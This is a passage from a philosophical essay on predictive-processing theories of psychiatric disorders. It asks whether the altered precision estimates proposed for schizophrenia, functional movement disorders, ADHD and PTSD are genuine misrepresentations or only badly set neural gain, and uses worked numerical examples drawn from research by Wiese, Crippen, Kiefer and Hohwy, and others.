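Patients sometimes perceive things more accurately than healthy people, which one would not expect if their disorders came from false precision estimates. In the force-matching task, participants feel a reference force and then try to reproduce it. Shergill and colleagues found in 2003 that healthy people press too hard with their own fingers but match the force accurately when they use a joystick to make a robot press. In 2005 they found that patients with schizophrenia overshoot less. Weissbach and Pareés report weaker sensory attenuation in functional movement disorders too, which should make these patients more accurate at the same task.

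Wiese's *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations* explains these results using the same theory of movement as the 2012 account of functional symptoms. The brain lowers the precision it assigns to signals from the still limb so that they don't correct its prediction of movement. This makes a person less sure how hard she is pressing, so she presses harder to be confident that she has matched the force.

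Suppose, using invented numbers, that she stops when she is 95% sure she has reached a force of 3 newtons. If her brain treats the pressure signal as having a standard deviation of 0.3 newtons, she stops at about 3.5 newtons. If attenuation reduces the estimated precision to a quarter of its original value, the standard deviation doubles to 0.6 newtons and she stops at about 4 newtons.

Wiese suggests that patients with schizophrenia lower sensory precision less than normal and instead start movements by raising the precision of the prediction. He relies on simulations by Brown and colleagues (2013) that tested this idea. Without normal attenuation, the simulated agent perceived the force it applied more accurately but also concluded that something outside was pushing against it. Adams and colleagues describe such behaviour as "paradoxically more accurate than Bayes-optimal". During movement,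 sensory input always indicates less force than the brain predicts, since otherwise the reflexes would have nothing to correct. If the brain treats this shortfall as precise, it has to explain it, and an opposing force would do so.

An older theory explains the overshoot without any change in precision. It proposes that the brain uses a copy of each motor command to predict the resulting sensations, and that accurate predictions make those sensations feel weaker. Brown and colleagues object that the predictability of a self-produced sensation did not affect attenuation in a 2008 experiment. They add that movement also dulls touches applied by an experimenter, which the brain could not predict from the motor command.

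Experiments on tickling give mixed evidence. In 1999 Blakemore and colleagues had people tickle themselves through a robot and found that unpredictable disturbances to the movement made the touch more ticklish, as the older theory implies. Van Doorn and colleagues (2015) repeated the test with disturbances that participants did not notice, and found no effect. When they told participants to look out for disturbances, even an external touch felt no more ticklish than a self-produced one, perhaps because the task drew attention away from the touch. Wiese thinks these results favour the precision theory, since attention should affect precision but does not make a disturbance more predictable. But the theory needs a further assumption about how the brain models the robot to explain the 1999 result, and Wiese accepts that this explanation may need more validation.

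### Does healthy movement depend on a false estimate?

Wiese argues that if the precision theory of movement is right, healthy people misrepresent the precision of their senses every time they act. On this theory, just before a movement, the brain treats signals from the still limb as unreliable, however noisy they actually are. He also argues that this error is useful in itself, unlike the error of a watch that loses ten seconds a day, which may be good enough but would be better if it kept perfect time. If the brain corrected its estimate, the person could hardly move, or could move only by raising the precision of her predictions, which would lead to the false conclusions that Brown and colleagues simulated.

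Wiese compares the error to parents' tendency to think their children better than average, which may make them better parents whether or not it is true. He is less certain about the prediction of movement itself, which is also false until the limb moves. It may be more like a desire, since its role is to bring about what it describes, and a desire is not false because it is not yet satisfied. This reasoning does not apply to the low precision estimate, because moving the limb does not make the earlier signals any noisier.

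One might reply that attenuation is a control setting, not a belief. A person who turns down the radio to answer the phone does not think the news has become less reliable. Wiese considers a version of this reply in which the estimate is merely a switch that turns the senses off. He answers that people in the force-matching task can still feel how hard they are pressing, so attenuated signals have some influence and the estimate still acts as a weight on prediction errors. This shows that attenuation comes in degrees, but a control setting can also come in degrees, as a radio's volume does.

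The philosopher Andy Clark raised a related objection. If attention is the process of optimising precision, the lowered value should be optimal, so it seems odd to call it a misrepresentation. Wiese replies that the value is optimal for action but still does not match the signals' actual precision. He also responds to the suggestion that the value's function is only to direct attention, arguing that attention is a process, whereas precision estimates are representations that the model uses to explain it. This reply assumes what is in dispute, because someone who thinks of attenuation as a control setting would deny that these values represent anything.

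On either view, comparing patients with healthy people does not support the first step of the argument. If Wiese is right, healthy people's estimates of sensory precision are false whenever they move, and the patients' estimates are closer to the truth. If attenuation is only a control setting, neither group's setting is false. The patients might still overestimate the precision of their predictions of movement, but the evidence for this comes from the simulation. Wiese also infers from the theory that healthy people underestimate the precision of their senses, and he cites no measurement of how noisy the signals are.

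### What the hollow mask shows

Some patients with schizophrenia resist illusions, and are more likely than other people to see that a hollow mask is hollow. Adams and colleagues mention this alongside resistance to the size-weight illusion, in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier. They say that resistance to the hollow-mask illusion depends on the patient's current state. This is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that some acute symptoms come from priors becoming more precise, unless the change affects only beliefs more abstract than those about the shape of a face.

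Whether a prior about faces is well calibrated depends on all the faces a person meets, so one mask can't show that healthy people's prior is too precise and that the patients' is right. Suppose that one face in 10,000 is hollow, and that hollow faces always give a certain pattern of shading, which ordinary faces give 1% of the time. Someone who knows these figures and sees the pattern should still think there is only about a 1% chance that the face is hollow. She will misjudge the mask even though the same prior makes her right about nearly every other face.

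Now suppose another person has a weaker prior, giving hollow faces a probability of 2%. The same pattern makes her 67% confident that the face is hollow. She sees the mask correctly, but she will also mistake about 100 ordinary faces for hollow ones in every 10,000 faces she sees. Her success with the mask comes from a false prior. An experimenter who showed her only hollow masks would conclude that she perceives faces better than other people do.

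According to the precision theory, healthy people overshoot in force matching because their brains use a precision value that does not match the signal. In the hollow-mask illusion, by contrast, most people could fail to see that the mask is hollow even if their prior matched the distribution of faces exactly. The accuracy of a percept is poor evidence of whether the precision estimate is correct.

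### Too precise by whose standard?

Since accuracy does not reliably distinguish patients from healthy people, researchers may be relying on some other standard when they call a precision estimate too high. In the July 2026 review *Errors or Adaptations?*, Crippen argues that they often do. He thinks predictive-processing accounts assume a typical way to weigh evidence and treat departures from it as faults. If so, the prefix in "hyperprecise" presents a judgement about how a brain should work as an empirical finding.

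Crippen gives the example of a student with ADHD who cannot work in a library because she can hear a tennis ball bouncing ten storeys below. Theorists might say that her expectation of a quiet room is too precise, so even a faint sound violates it. Crippen contrasts her with the Ariaal nomads of Kenya, among whom people with traits associated with ADHD do better at things that matter to them, such as securing food. He asks whether, if the student's sensitivity is a disorder, a nomad would acquire one by moving to an industrial society and recover by going home.

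A precision estimate can be true in one place and false in another if it is about how reliable a source is in the place where the estimate is used. Crippen notes that in Tokyo, where few people cross against the lights, a pedestrian can safely follow the people around her. If she kept doing so in Cairo, she would overestimate how reliable other pedestrians are as a guide. Her estimate would become false when she moved and true again when she returned, just as a belief about the weather can be true in one city and false in another. It would be odd to say that she falls ill on the flight, but that is a reason to separate false estimates from disorders, not to deny that the estimate has an objective standard.

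In the student's case, however, such a standard is hard to find. How much noise she will accept in a library is not obviously an estimate of how reliable anything is, so there is no actual precision to compare it with. Crippen's charge is justified here, because researchers who call her expectation too precise can only mean that other people tolerate more noise or that she would be better off if she did.

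Crippen also discusses vigilance in people with post-traumatic stress disorder. The models attribute it to overly precise expectations of threat, but for someone in a violent home, reacting to a creaking floorboard may be sensible. He adds that her precautions may prevent the danger she expected, so the gap between what she feared and what happened does not show that she was mistaken. He concludes that we cannot tell from precision alone where reasonable caution ends, since this also depends on the risks in a person's environment and the consequences of each kind of error.

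A defender of the models can accept much of this by distinguishing caution from belief. If ignoring a real intruder would be 100 times as bad as getting up for nothing, it is worth getting up whenever the chance of an intruder is more than about 1%. A woman who checks every creak may believe, correctly, that there is probably nobody there. Her caution would not show that her precision estimates are false, so a researcher who concluded from it that they were would be making the mistake Crippen describes.

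The point about precautions also has an answer. The prediction "He will get in if I leave the door unlocked" remains true when she locks it and nobody gets in. Models of action such as the one Schwartenbeck and colleagues use predict what will happen under each possible plan, so the absence of the harm she avoided need not count as a prediction error.

People usually judge the interval between a voluntary action and its effect to be shorter than it is. This shortening, called intentional binding, was weak or absent in patients with schizophrenia at an Italian hospital, and Rossetti and colleagues took this as evidence that the patients' brains predict the effects of their actions poorly. In his discussion of agency, the sense of controlling one's own actions, Crippen replies that binding varies between cultures and that depressive traits also reduce it, and he asks, "aberrant from whose perspective?"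 Reduced binding may be another case in which the unusual result is the more accurate one, because someone who shortens the interval less should judge it more accurately, other things being equal.

Crippen's evidence about schizophrenia rates is weaker. He reports that a study of 46,503 people in 33 countries linked low agency to mental illness in Western countries but not in East Asia, and that most Asian countries have lower rates of schizophrenia than the United States. But how much control people say they have over their lives is different from how well their brains predict the effects of moving a hand. Crippen also acknowledges that poverty and biased diagnosis complicate such comparisons.

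He does not reject the framework or deny that many patients need treatment. He also points out that all of medicine relies on norms, for example when doctors decide which blood pressure is too high. Unlike a blood pressure reading, a precision estimate can in principle be checked against the actual precision, regardless of what is typical or healthy. Researchers lose this advantage when they compare patients only with controls.

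### Mechanism or new vocabulary?

Even a well-chosen standard would help little if "precision" were only a new name for the symptoms. Crippen complains that the literature often rewords familiar ideas, calling the sense of self a "predictive self-model" and neural activity "predictive signalling". Alotaibi asks in more detail whether predictive-coding models identify mechanisms or merely redescribe what clinicians already observe. As with functional tremor, the answer depends on whether researchers can detect altered precision independently of the symptoms.

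Alotaibi gives three examples in which proposed measures of the mechanism fail to match behaviour. In schizophrenia, the size of the reduction in mismatch negativity does not reliably predict how fast patients learn. Anxious people have strong prediction-error responses when outcomes are uncertain and unpleasant, but their beliefs do not change accordingly. Beta waves, a brain rhythm that many researchers treat as a marker of precision, do not always change with the uncertainty that experimenters create. This last finding matters most here because researchers would not need to rely on reported confidence if they had a dependable brain marker of estimated precision.

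Alotaibi also says the models lose support if supposed prediction-error signals are not reliably related to learning, if beliefs stay the same after clear and lasting changes in the environment, or if markers of precision do not vary with uncertainty. They also lose support if simpler models explain the same data. In studies of depression, for example, models of reward learning have predicted particular impairments more directly than the idea of altered precision has.

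*Can an algorithm become delusional?* (2023) makes the more fundamental criticism that researchers in computational psychiatry design their experiments to confirm faults in the inferential processes they already assume. Model fitting carries this risk because fitting a model with a precision parameter always produces a value for it. If every model under comparison has such a parameter, a group difference caused by something else, such as boredom, may appear as a difference in precision.

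Defenders have several replies. Alotaibi points out that researchers can now estimate quantities such as prior precision and learning rate for individual participants, so these terms are no longer just metaphors. Some studies that model how brain regions influence each other have also found that inhibition in cortical circuits changed when experimenters manipulated precision. The mismatches between brain signals and behaviour may mean that researchers have chosen the wrong signals, in which case the theory of inference could still be right. Predictive coding can also relate low-level sensory differences to high-level behaviour within one model, which theories of reward learning rarely attempt.

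Some of these replies are stronger than others. Describing sensory sensitivity and rigid behaviour in the same terms may not explain either, and a theory is hard to test if any failed prediction can be attributed to the choice of signal. Experimental changes in precision are better evidence, especially if the same parameter then predicts behaviour in a different task. Results that a redescription of the symptoms would not lead us to expect are also better evidence. For example, patients with schizophrenia have a slight advantage in following a target that reverses without warning. These results support the claim that precision is altered, but they do not establish that the altered value is wrong.

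### Measuring the actual precision

To call an estimate false, an experimenter has to know the actual precision, and cannot simply infer it from the weight a participant gives the signal. One source of evidence is how much her answers vary. Suppose an experimenter plays the same sound many times, and after each one a participant reports where it came from and how sure she is. Her average answer gives the weight on the signal, and her confidence gives her posterior precision. Together they give the precision she uses for the signal. The variance of her answers depends on the actual noise:

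variance of answers = weight² / actual precision of the signal

Three participants could then give the same average answer for different reasons.

| Participant | Weight on the signal | Variance she computes for her posterior | Precision she uses for the signal | Variance of her answers | Actual precision of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.64 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.16 | 4 |
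| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |

A and B are equally confident and use the same precision for their signals, but A overestimates hers fourfold, while B is right because she has sharper hearing. If most people's signals had a precision of 1, B's estimate would be unusual without being false. Karvelis and colleagues' explanation of weak biases in people with strong autistic traits describes someone like B. C is right about her signal but gives her prior a precision of only 0.25, which is correct if the positions sounds usually come from have a variance of 4, but too low if the variance is 1.

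The calculation assumes that answers vary only because the signal is noisy. If A pointed clumsily, her answers would vary more and her hearing would seem worse than it is. The experimenter could measure her clumsiness separately by asking her to point at sounds that are easy to locate, much as Smith and colleagues used audible tones to check how well participants could press a key. Paying her for accuracy would also help, because the experimenter could then partly control what mistakes cost her.

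Another method is to add so much external noise that the participant's own noise hardly matters. The experimenter then knows the actual precision, as with the gusts of wind in Fang and Piray's task, but the participant's estimate is mostly of the external noise.

Neither method transfers easily to the clinical cases. An experimenter cannot play a patient the same heartbeat a hundred times, and the noise between her heart and her brain is hard to measure. For a delusion about neighbours, there is no agreed value for how reliably a glance or a closed curtain indicates their intentions. Researchers could ask a patient for many judgements about other people's intentions and compare her confidence with how often she is right. This would reveal miscalibration, but not whether the cause was a false precision estimate, a false prior about people or a poor memory for her mistakes.

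## Is a wrong precision estimate a misrepresentation or only a badly set gain?

On a deflationary view of precision, a neuron with too much gain works badly without misrepresenting anything. It is like an amplifier set too high for the room it is in. The setting distorts the music, but it is not false, because it doesn't represent the room or the music. On this view, even a perfect measurement of the noise in a patient's signals would show only that her gain did not suit them.

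The second step of the argument for self-representation requires a wrong precision estimate to be false in the way a belief is false, so it is incompatible with this view.

### The belief and the value behind it

A listener who hears the distorted music might wrongly conclude that the singer is shouting. The amplifier helps to explain her false belief, but this does not make its setting false too. Similarly, a man who wrongly believes that his neighbours are plotting against him misrepresents his neighbours, whatever precision turns out to be. Both sides can accept this, and can agree that the system in the worked example may be wrong when it concludes that the sound came from 8. They disagree about whether the 4 it used as the precision of its signal can also be a misrepresentation.

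The philosopher Nicoletta Orlandi holds a general version of the deflationary view. In *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, Kiefer and Hohwy (2017) quote her claim that priors and likelihoods are features that "incline visual systems toward certain configurations". She denies that accuracy conditions are central to what they are.

Dolega explains in *Moderate Predictive Processing* that Orlandi relies on William Ramsey's test for representation, which a state passes only if it does the job of standing in for something else. Responding reliably to a thing is not enough. The immune system reliably produces antibodies in response to infections, but nobody thinks that antibodies represent infections. Similarly, gain that rose and fell with the noise in a signal might respond to the noise without representing it.

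Dolega replies that parts that would each fail the test alone can form a whole that passes. A place cell in a rat's hippocampus fires when the rat is in a particular location, so each cell works like a simple detector. But together the cells seem to form a map that the rat uses to plan its route. A gain value might also be part of a representation, depending on how the brain sets and uses it.

### Two distances from the truth

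Kiefer and Hohwy answer Orlandi in a similar way. They argue that a generative model as a whole represents the environment, because its structure resembles the environment's causal structure and the system exploits this resemblance. Each part gets its content from its place in the model, much as a dot on a map stands for a town because of its relation to the other marks. In a model of hearing, the number for the spread of signals around their source would stand for their actual spread.

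To measure misrepresentation, Kiefer and Hohwy use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. For distributions a and b over a set of hypotheses h, it is

KL(a||b) = Σ a(h) × ln[a(h) / b(h)]

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive when they differ. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

They define two measures. The internal one, KL(q(h)||p(h|e)), compares the system's belief, q(h), with p(h|e), the posterior that its own generative model implies given the evidence. It is positive when the system draws the wrong conclusion from its own model. The external one, KL(p(h|e)||c(h)), compares that posterior with c(h), the actual distribution of causes in the environment.

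Applying these measures to the worked example takes one adaptation, which is to let c(h) be the posterior that follows from the correct precisions. That posterior has a mean of 5 and a variance of 0.5. The system that overrates its signal holds a posterior with a mean of 8 and a variance of 0.2. If it calculates exactly, this is also what its own model implies, so the internal measure is 0. For two Gaussians with means m₁ and m₂ and variances v₁ and v₂, the divergence is

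½ × [ln(v₂ / v₁) + (v₁ + (m₁ − m₂)²) / v₂ − 1]

which here gives

½ × [ln(0.5 / 0.2) + (0.2 + 9) / 0.5 − 1] ≈ 9.16 nats

| System | Posterior its model implies | Belief it reaches | Internal measure | External measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct precisions, exact inference | Mean 5, variance 0.5 | Mean 5, variance 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Signal precision of 4, exact inference | Mean 8, variance 0.2 | Mean 8, variance 0.2 | 0 | 9.16 |
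| Signal precision of 0.25, exact inference | Mean 2, variance 0.8 | Mean 2, variance 0.8 | 0 | 9.07 |
| Correct precisions, but it stops calculating too early | Mean 5, variance 0.5 | Mean 4, variance 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |

If this adaptation is sound, exact inference with a wrong precision is an error only by the external measure. Schwartenbeck and colleagues' distinction between faulty inference and a faulty model has the same consequence. A patient's brain could therefore infer correctly under its own model and still misrepresent the world.

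Most of the 9.16 nats come from the distance between the two means, and only 0.16 come from overconfidence. A signal of 10 is also very unusual for this prior. Averaged over the signals the system would normally receive, the divergence is 0.34 nats when the system overrates their precision and 0.24 nats when it underrates their precision. The two errors increase the average squared error equally, but the divergence penalises overconfidence more.

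Kiefer and Hohwy point out that an animal can use only the internal measure, because calculating the external one requires knowing the actual causes. So if a system infers exactly but with the wrong precision, the internal measure does not reveal the mistake. They expect the two measures to converge with learning, since the model improves as the world corrects its predictions.

Kirchhoff and Robertson (2018), in *Enactivism and predictive processing*, reject the whole approach. They argue that the KL divergence is a measure of relative entropy, that relative entropy reduces to covariance, and that facts about covariance do not entail facts about content. For example, a footpath gets muddier the more it rains, but the path cannot be wrong about the rain. Their conclusion does not depend on the step from entropy to covariance. The KL divergence between the distributions of tree heights in two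 forests will probably be positive, although neither forest misrepresents the other.

This objection succeeds if the divergence is supposed to prove that a system has representations. But Kiefer and Hohwy derive content from exploited resemblance and use the divergence to measure how inaccurate that content is. The 9.16 nats therefore measure the error if the system represents where the sound came from, but they cannot establish that the precision value represents anything.

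### Senders, receivers and noise

*Teleosemantics* is a family of theories according to which a state gets its content from what evolution or learning selected it to do. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, apply Ruth Millikan's version. In it, a representation is a signal that a sender produces and a receiver responds to by adjusting its behaviour. The two cooperate to bring about some effect, but their success depends on a state of the world that the receiver cannot observe, so the receiver has to rely on the signal. If the receiver does better by using the signal than by ignoring it, the theory explains this by a relation between the signal and that state, which is the signal's truth condition.

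Pain and Mann use this definition for predictions and prediction errors. We can extend it to gain if we treat whatever sets the gain as the sender, and the cells that revise an estimate in response to weighted prediction errors as the receiver. The hidden state is then how noisy the signals are, and the effect is an accurate estimate.

Suppose a listener spends half her time in a quiet room, where her signals have a precision of 4, and half in a noisy one, where their precision is 0.25. Her prior has a precision of 1 in both rooms.

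| How the gain is set | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| High in the quiet room, low in the noisy room | 0.50 |
| The best single value for both rooms | 0.68 |
| Low in the quiet room, high in the noisy room | 1.63 |

If she ignored the signals, her average squared error would be 1. Variable gain therefore helps her only if it matches the noise, and the wrong match is worse than having no signals. If evolution or learning shaped the mechanism that sets the gain because of this benefit, the mechanism's output has a truth condition and can be false.

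Pain and Mann distinguish a signal's descriptive relation to the state of the world from its directive relation to the effect it should help produce. In simple systems the two go together, so one signal means both that something is the case and that the receiver should act on it. Low gain could then mean both "these signals are noisy" and "give them little weight". This weakens the deflationary argument, because even if gain is a control setting, it could also be a description.

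Sensory attenuation, which on the precision theory allows a still limb to move, is a harder case. Assigning low precision to the limb's signals would help it move just as much if those signals were very precise, so the low estimate doesn't succeed by matching their noise. On Pain and Mann's definition, the estimate seems to have a directive relation to movement but no truth condition about noise. This counts against Wiese's argument that healthy people misrepresent the precision of their senses whenever they move. Wiese could reply that the same mechanism also sets precision for perception, so its signals keep their ordinary meaning. Pain and Mann take a similar view of predictions. When a rat is about to press a lever, its brain predicts the sensations of a pressed lever, and they accept that this prediction misrepresents the lever until the rat presses it.

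The definition also separates two ways gain could be wrong in a patient. The sender could produce the wrong signal, as it would if the brain had learned that a poor source was reliable. Or the sender could produce the right signal and the receiver could fail to respond because a drug or an illness had affected its receptors. In that case the fault is closer to missing a message than to receiving a false one. This may better describe the effect of ketamine, which blocks NMDA receptors on the cells whose gain is at issue. A defender of misrepresentation could treat the altered gain itself as the signal and the next cells in line as its receivers, but would then need evidence that those cells use it as a signal. Reduced gain is therefore not automatically a false estimate, even on a theory that allows precision estimates to be false.

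### A number and what it measures

Frances Egan, another philosopher, distinguishes mathematical from cognitive content. In *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?*, Wiese uses Egan's example of a cash register. When a customer buys an apple and a pear for €1 each, the register enters two successive states that each represent 1, then a third that represents 2. These numbers are the states' mathematical contents. The first state also stands for the price of the apple, and this is a cognitive content. Egan thinks that cognitive contents depend on what we want to explain, but Wiese argues that one can accept her distinction and still hold that they are real.

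Wiese counts precision estimates among the core mathematical contents of predictive processing, alongside estimates, predictions and prediction errors. If he is right, the brain's gain can represent the number 4, but a number on its own is neither true nor false. A cash register can add 1 and 1 incorrectly, or it can add them correctly and still give the wrong total because an apple entered as €1 costs €2. The second error is possible only because the number stands for a price. Similarly, the system that infers exactly with a precision of 4 calculates correctly, and its precision value can be false only if it stands for how reliable the signal is.

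Clinical models generally assume this cognitive content. Wiese quotes Hohwy's description of a person who expects the sensory signal "to be noisier than it really is", which compares an expectation with a fact. But using such language doesn't show that it is justified. A mathematical description limits what a state can stand for but doesn't fully determine it. For example, it would be wrong to describe the cash register as doubling the price of the first item, even though this fits its behaviour when two items cost the same. A simple description leaves many possibilities open, and Wiese says that most current models in predictive processing are still fairly simple.

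Wiese also emphasises that only relative precision affects how much influence an estimate has. If the brain stored only the gain on a prediction error, and not the separate precisions of the signal and the prior, it could be wrong about their ratio, but there would be no fact about whether it overrated the signal or underrated the prior. This differs from the experimenter's difficulty in telling the two errors apart, because more data could not reveal a distinction the brain did not make. The brain would make that distinction if it also computed and used the precision of its posterior.

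### Does the falsity explain the failure?

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea says that correct representation can explain why a system's behaviour succeeds, and misrepresentation can explain why something goes wrong later. His example of misrepresentation is delusion, in which patients' lives go badly partly because they radically misrepresent the world. But he explains the effects of brain lesions and of priming (earlier exposure to a stimulus that changes the response to a later one) by the physical properties of the representing states, not by their content.

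High gain could cause trouble either by misrepresenting reliability or simply by being badly set. During a seizure, neurons excite each other too strongly, and saying that they overestimate the reliability of their inputs adds nothing to the explanation. By contrast, when experimenters led healthy people to expect strong visual signals, the participants became more confident but no more accurate. Explaining this result depends on what they expected the signals to be like. If those expectations changed their precision estimates, their confidence was unjustified partly because the estimates were false.

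A mismatch between a gain and its setting can explain a failure without the gain misrepresenting anything, just as a badly fitting shoe can cause a blister without misrepresenting the foot. For example, a weight of 0.8 is right for a signal with a precision of 4 and too high for one with a precision of 1. The mismatch seems to explain why the weight works badly for the second signal, but pointing this out is not enough to pass the test.

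Shea's theory requires more than a good or bad fit. A system must rely on internal states that bear useful relations to its surroundings, and compute with them to perform a task. He adds that many systems achieve stable results in other ways. A frog whose brain has been destroyed, for example, can still wipe an irritant from various parts of its skin, perhaps using only a collection of direct reflexes. So even if a brain responded sensibly to changes in noise, we would still have to find out whether it did so by computing with an estimate.

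### Estimates that can be corrected

Second-order errors, from which a system can learn the right precision, might provide the kind of evidence that is missing. Granier, Petrovici and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence and second-order errors in cortical circuits*, propose that each area of the cortex sends the area below both a prediction and an estimate of the prediction's precision, which they call its confidence. For a precision estimate π and a prediction error e, the second-order error is

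δ = (1/π − e²) / 2

The term 1/π is the squared error that the system expects. If the actual squared error is larger, δ is negative and the synapses that carry confidence weaken. If it is smaller, δ is positive and they strengthen. δ averages zero only if the precision estimate is correct.

Suppose the system finds out where each sound came from, so its errors reflect only the noise in its signal, and their squares average 1. A precision estimate of 4 implies an average squared error of 0.25, so δ averages −0.375 and pushes the estimate down. An estimate of 0.25 implies an average squared error of 4, so δ averages 1.5 and pushes the estimate up. The corrections average zero when the estimate is 1, the actual precision.

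This mechanism favours a representational reading because the brain would check the value against the signals, which an ordinary amplifier does not do. Some radios adjust their own gain when a station is too loud, but they aim for a volume that a designer chose and could have set differently. In the model of Granier and colleagues, nobody chooses the end point, because the correction stops at the actual precision, which is what the estimate would be about.

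However, correction is not quite enough to make a value a representation. Something else must also use the value. A float in a fuel tank settles at the level of the fuel without anyone choosing where it should stop, but by itself it is just a floating object. Once it moves the needle of a gauge that a driver relies on, it is reasonable to say that the gauge can be wrong.

In the model, the brain multiplies prediction errors by its confidence, or precision, which therefore acts as gain. It also uses confidence to work out what is causing its input. Granier and colleagues demonstrated this second use with a small simulated network that had to sort points into two classes with the same mean but different spreads. The task is like guessing which of two people threw a dart when both aim at the centre of the board but one is less steady. A standard predictive-coding network failed because it used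 only a point's distance from the mean. The network with second-order errors succeeded because it also used how well each class predicted that distance. It used a learned precision as information about the classes, which is hard to describe as only a change in gain.

If patients' estimates are wrong for years, a model of this kind also raises the question of why the brain does not correct them. The correcting mechanism might be faulty. A value that no longer responds to correction could still be false, just as a fuel gauge stuck at "full" gives a wrong reading as the tank empties. But the clinical models would then have to explain why correction fails as well as why the value is wrong.

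This is still a theory, supported so far by simulations. Granier and colleagues suggest, as a prediction for experiments to test, that certain cells in the third layer of the cortex compute second-order errors. They cite recordings from rodents that heard or saw the same stimulus repeatedly. One type of inhibitory cell became more active and another less active, as expected if the first carried confidence and the second uncertainty. The recordings fit the proposal but did not measure second-order errors. The theory also places the precision of priors and the precision of incoming signals at different points in the circuit, so recordings from these points could eventually distinguish a fault in one from a fault in the other when both look the same in behaviour.

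### Looking for precision in the brain

Neuroscientists already have standards for deciding whether brain activity represents uncertainty. In *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022) note that the angle of a line is a feature of the world, while uncertainty about the angle is a property of an observer's belief. This uncertainty depends on the generative model the observer assumes, which may not be the true one. Researchers often compare the observer with an ideal one who knows the true model and reasons perfectly.

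The ideal observer can be too strict a standard. Walker and colleagues point out that a real observer has to work from the responses of her neurons, which add noise. If the image and the neurons each contribute noise with a variance of 1, the signal that reaches her has a variance of 2 and a precision of 0.5. An ideal observer of the image would use a precision of 1. She would be right to use 0.5, even though she would look underconfident next to the ideal observer.

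Walker and colleagues assess claims about the representation of uncertainty by the criteria of sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. Gain would be sensitive if it changed when the reliability of the signal changed, and specific if it responded to reliability and not to something that merely accompanies it. It would be invariant if its relationship to reliability stayed the same whether a sound was hard to locate because of an echo or because of traffic, and functional if the brain used its value.

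Gain best meets the criterion of functionality, because it weights the signals that cells pass on, although an amplifier's volume control does that too. It is weakest on specificity, because attention and the average reward in a situation may both change gain even when signals are no more reliable than before. Evidence on sensitivity is mixed, as beta waves do not always change with uncertainty. To show that gain represents precision, an experiment would have to vary the noise while keeping attention, reward and stimulus strength constant.

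Walker and colleagues describe a study by Vilares and colleagues that shows a limit of current methods. People estimated a hidden location from a cloud of dots scattered around it, and activity in their early visual cortex was higher when the dots were more widely scattered. This meets the sensitivity criterion, but a scattered cloud also looks different from a compact one, so the activity could reflect how the dots looked rather than how uncertain people were about the location.

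Geurts and colleagues showed people faint striped patterns and asked them to report the orientation of the stripes and how uncertain they were. The researchers modelled how activity in the visual cortex varies with orientation, then used the model to calculate from each trial's activity how uncertain the brain should be. This figure predicted how uncertain participants said they were, which is better evidence that the brain uses the information, but it depends on whether the model is correct.

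Neither result establishes a precision estimate of the kind the clinical models require. Vilares and colleagues found activity that followed the actual scatter of the dots, but this does not show what precision each participant's brain assigned to the dots. Geurts and colleagues studied uncertainty about the orientation. A participant's report of this uncertainty can reflect her prior as well as the signal, so a match with her report does not isolate an estimate of the signal's precision.

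It is also unclear where in the brain to look for representations of precision. Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel (2021), in *Representations of uncertainty*, ask whether the brain represents uncertainty at every stage of perception or only when it makes a decision. They see advantages in representing it at every stage but conclude that there is not enough behavioural evidence that the brain does so. If the brain represents uncertainty only when it makes a decision, gain in the sensory areas could be just a setting, as the deflationary view holds, but the confidence a person uses to decide could still be false. Many clinical models place the faulty precision at particular levels of a sensory hierarchy, so they need uncertainty to be represented at every stage, or something close to that.

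### Wrong once or wrong on average

A precision estimate describes the spread of errors across a source's signals, but a single signal has only one error, which may be small even if the source is unreliable. This makes it less obvious what it would mean for the estimate to be false on a particular occasion.

Suppose the next sound gives a signal of 2. The system that uses a precision of 4 estimates the location as 1.6, and the system that uses the correct precision of 1 estimates it as 1. If the prior is accurate, there is about a one in three chance that the sound came from somewhere closer to 1.6 than to 1, in which case the false precision estimate leads to the better answer. And even a perfectly calibrated system will often be wrong about where a particular sound came from. Kiefer and Hohwy accept this and describe their measures as measures of average misrepresentation.

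Second-order errors have the same limitation. Suppose the true precision is 1 but the system estimates 4. If the signal happens to be off by 0.5, the squared error is 0.25, exactly as expected under that estimate, so δ is zero and the system gets no indication that its estimate is four times too high. If the system correctly estimates 1 and the signal is off by 2, δ is −1.5 and the system slightly lowers its estimate. The errors lead the system to the correct value only on average, over many signals.

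Over many cases, the mistake shows up as miscalibration, a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Suppose both systems give ranges meant to contain the true location 95% of the time. The ranges from the system that uses a precision of 4 will contain it only about 71% of the time, and those from the system that uses 0.25 will contain it about 97% of the time.

A system can have false precision estimates and still be well calibrated overall. Suppose it sets the precision of its signal at 1.18 and that of its prior at 0.29, when both are actually 1. It gives the signal too much weight, 0.8, and its squared error averages 0.68. But the variance it computes for its posterior is also 0.68, so its 95% ranges contain the true location 95% of the time. An experimenter who checked only its overall calibration would find nothing wrong. She would find the errors if she looked separately at unusually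 large signals, because the system moves too far towards them.

A precision estimate is therefore more like the belief that a coin is fair than the belief that it will land heads on the next toss. If the coin is biased, the belief that it is fair is false before each toss, however the coin lands. Likewise, an estimate of 4 can be false each time the brain uses it, even when it does no harm. So the fact that a single signal cannot refute a precision estimate does not support the deflationary view.

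A further question is which signals an estimate is about. The listener who moves between a quiet and a noisy room receives signals with precisions of 4 and 0.25. If her brain uses one estimate for both rooms, the value that matches the overall spread of her errors is about 0.47. This is correct for all her signals taken together, but far too low for the quiet room and too high for the noisy one. In Granier and colleagues' model, confidence depends on what the higher areas currently represent, which suggests an answer. If those areas distinguish the rooms, each room has its own estimate, and each estimate can be false. If they do not, the single estimate covers both rooms and may be true. The error would then be her brain's failure to register which room she was in. A clinician who saw her rely too heavily on sounds in the noisy room would be wrong to infer that her brain had misjudged the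 average reliability of sounds across both rooms.

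## Would a false precision estimate be false about the system itself?

Even if gain represents precision, so that a wrong precision estimate is false, the argument for self-representation also needs the estimate to be about the system. Adams and colleagues think it is. In their example of the oversensitive warning light, they call the driver's mistake "quintessentially metacognitive" because they see her trust in the light as a belief about her belief that the engine is overheating.

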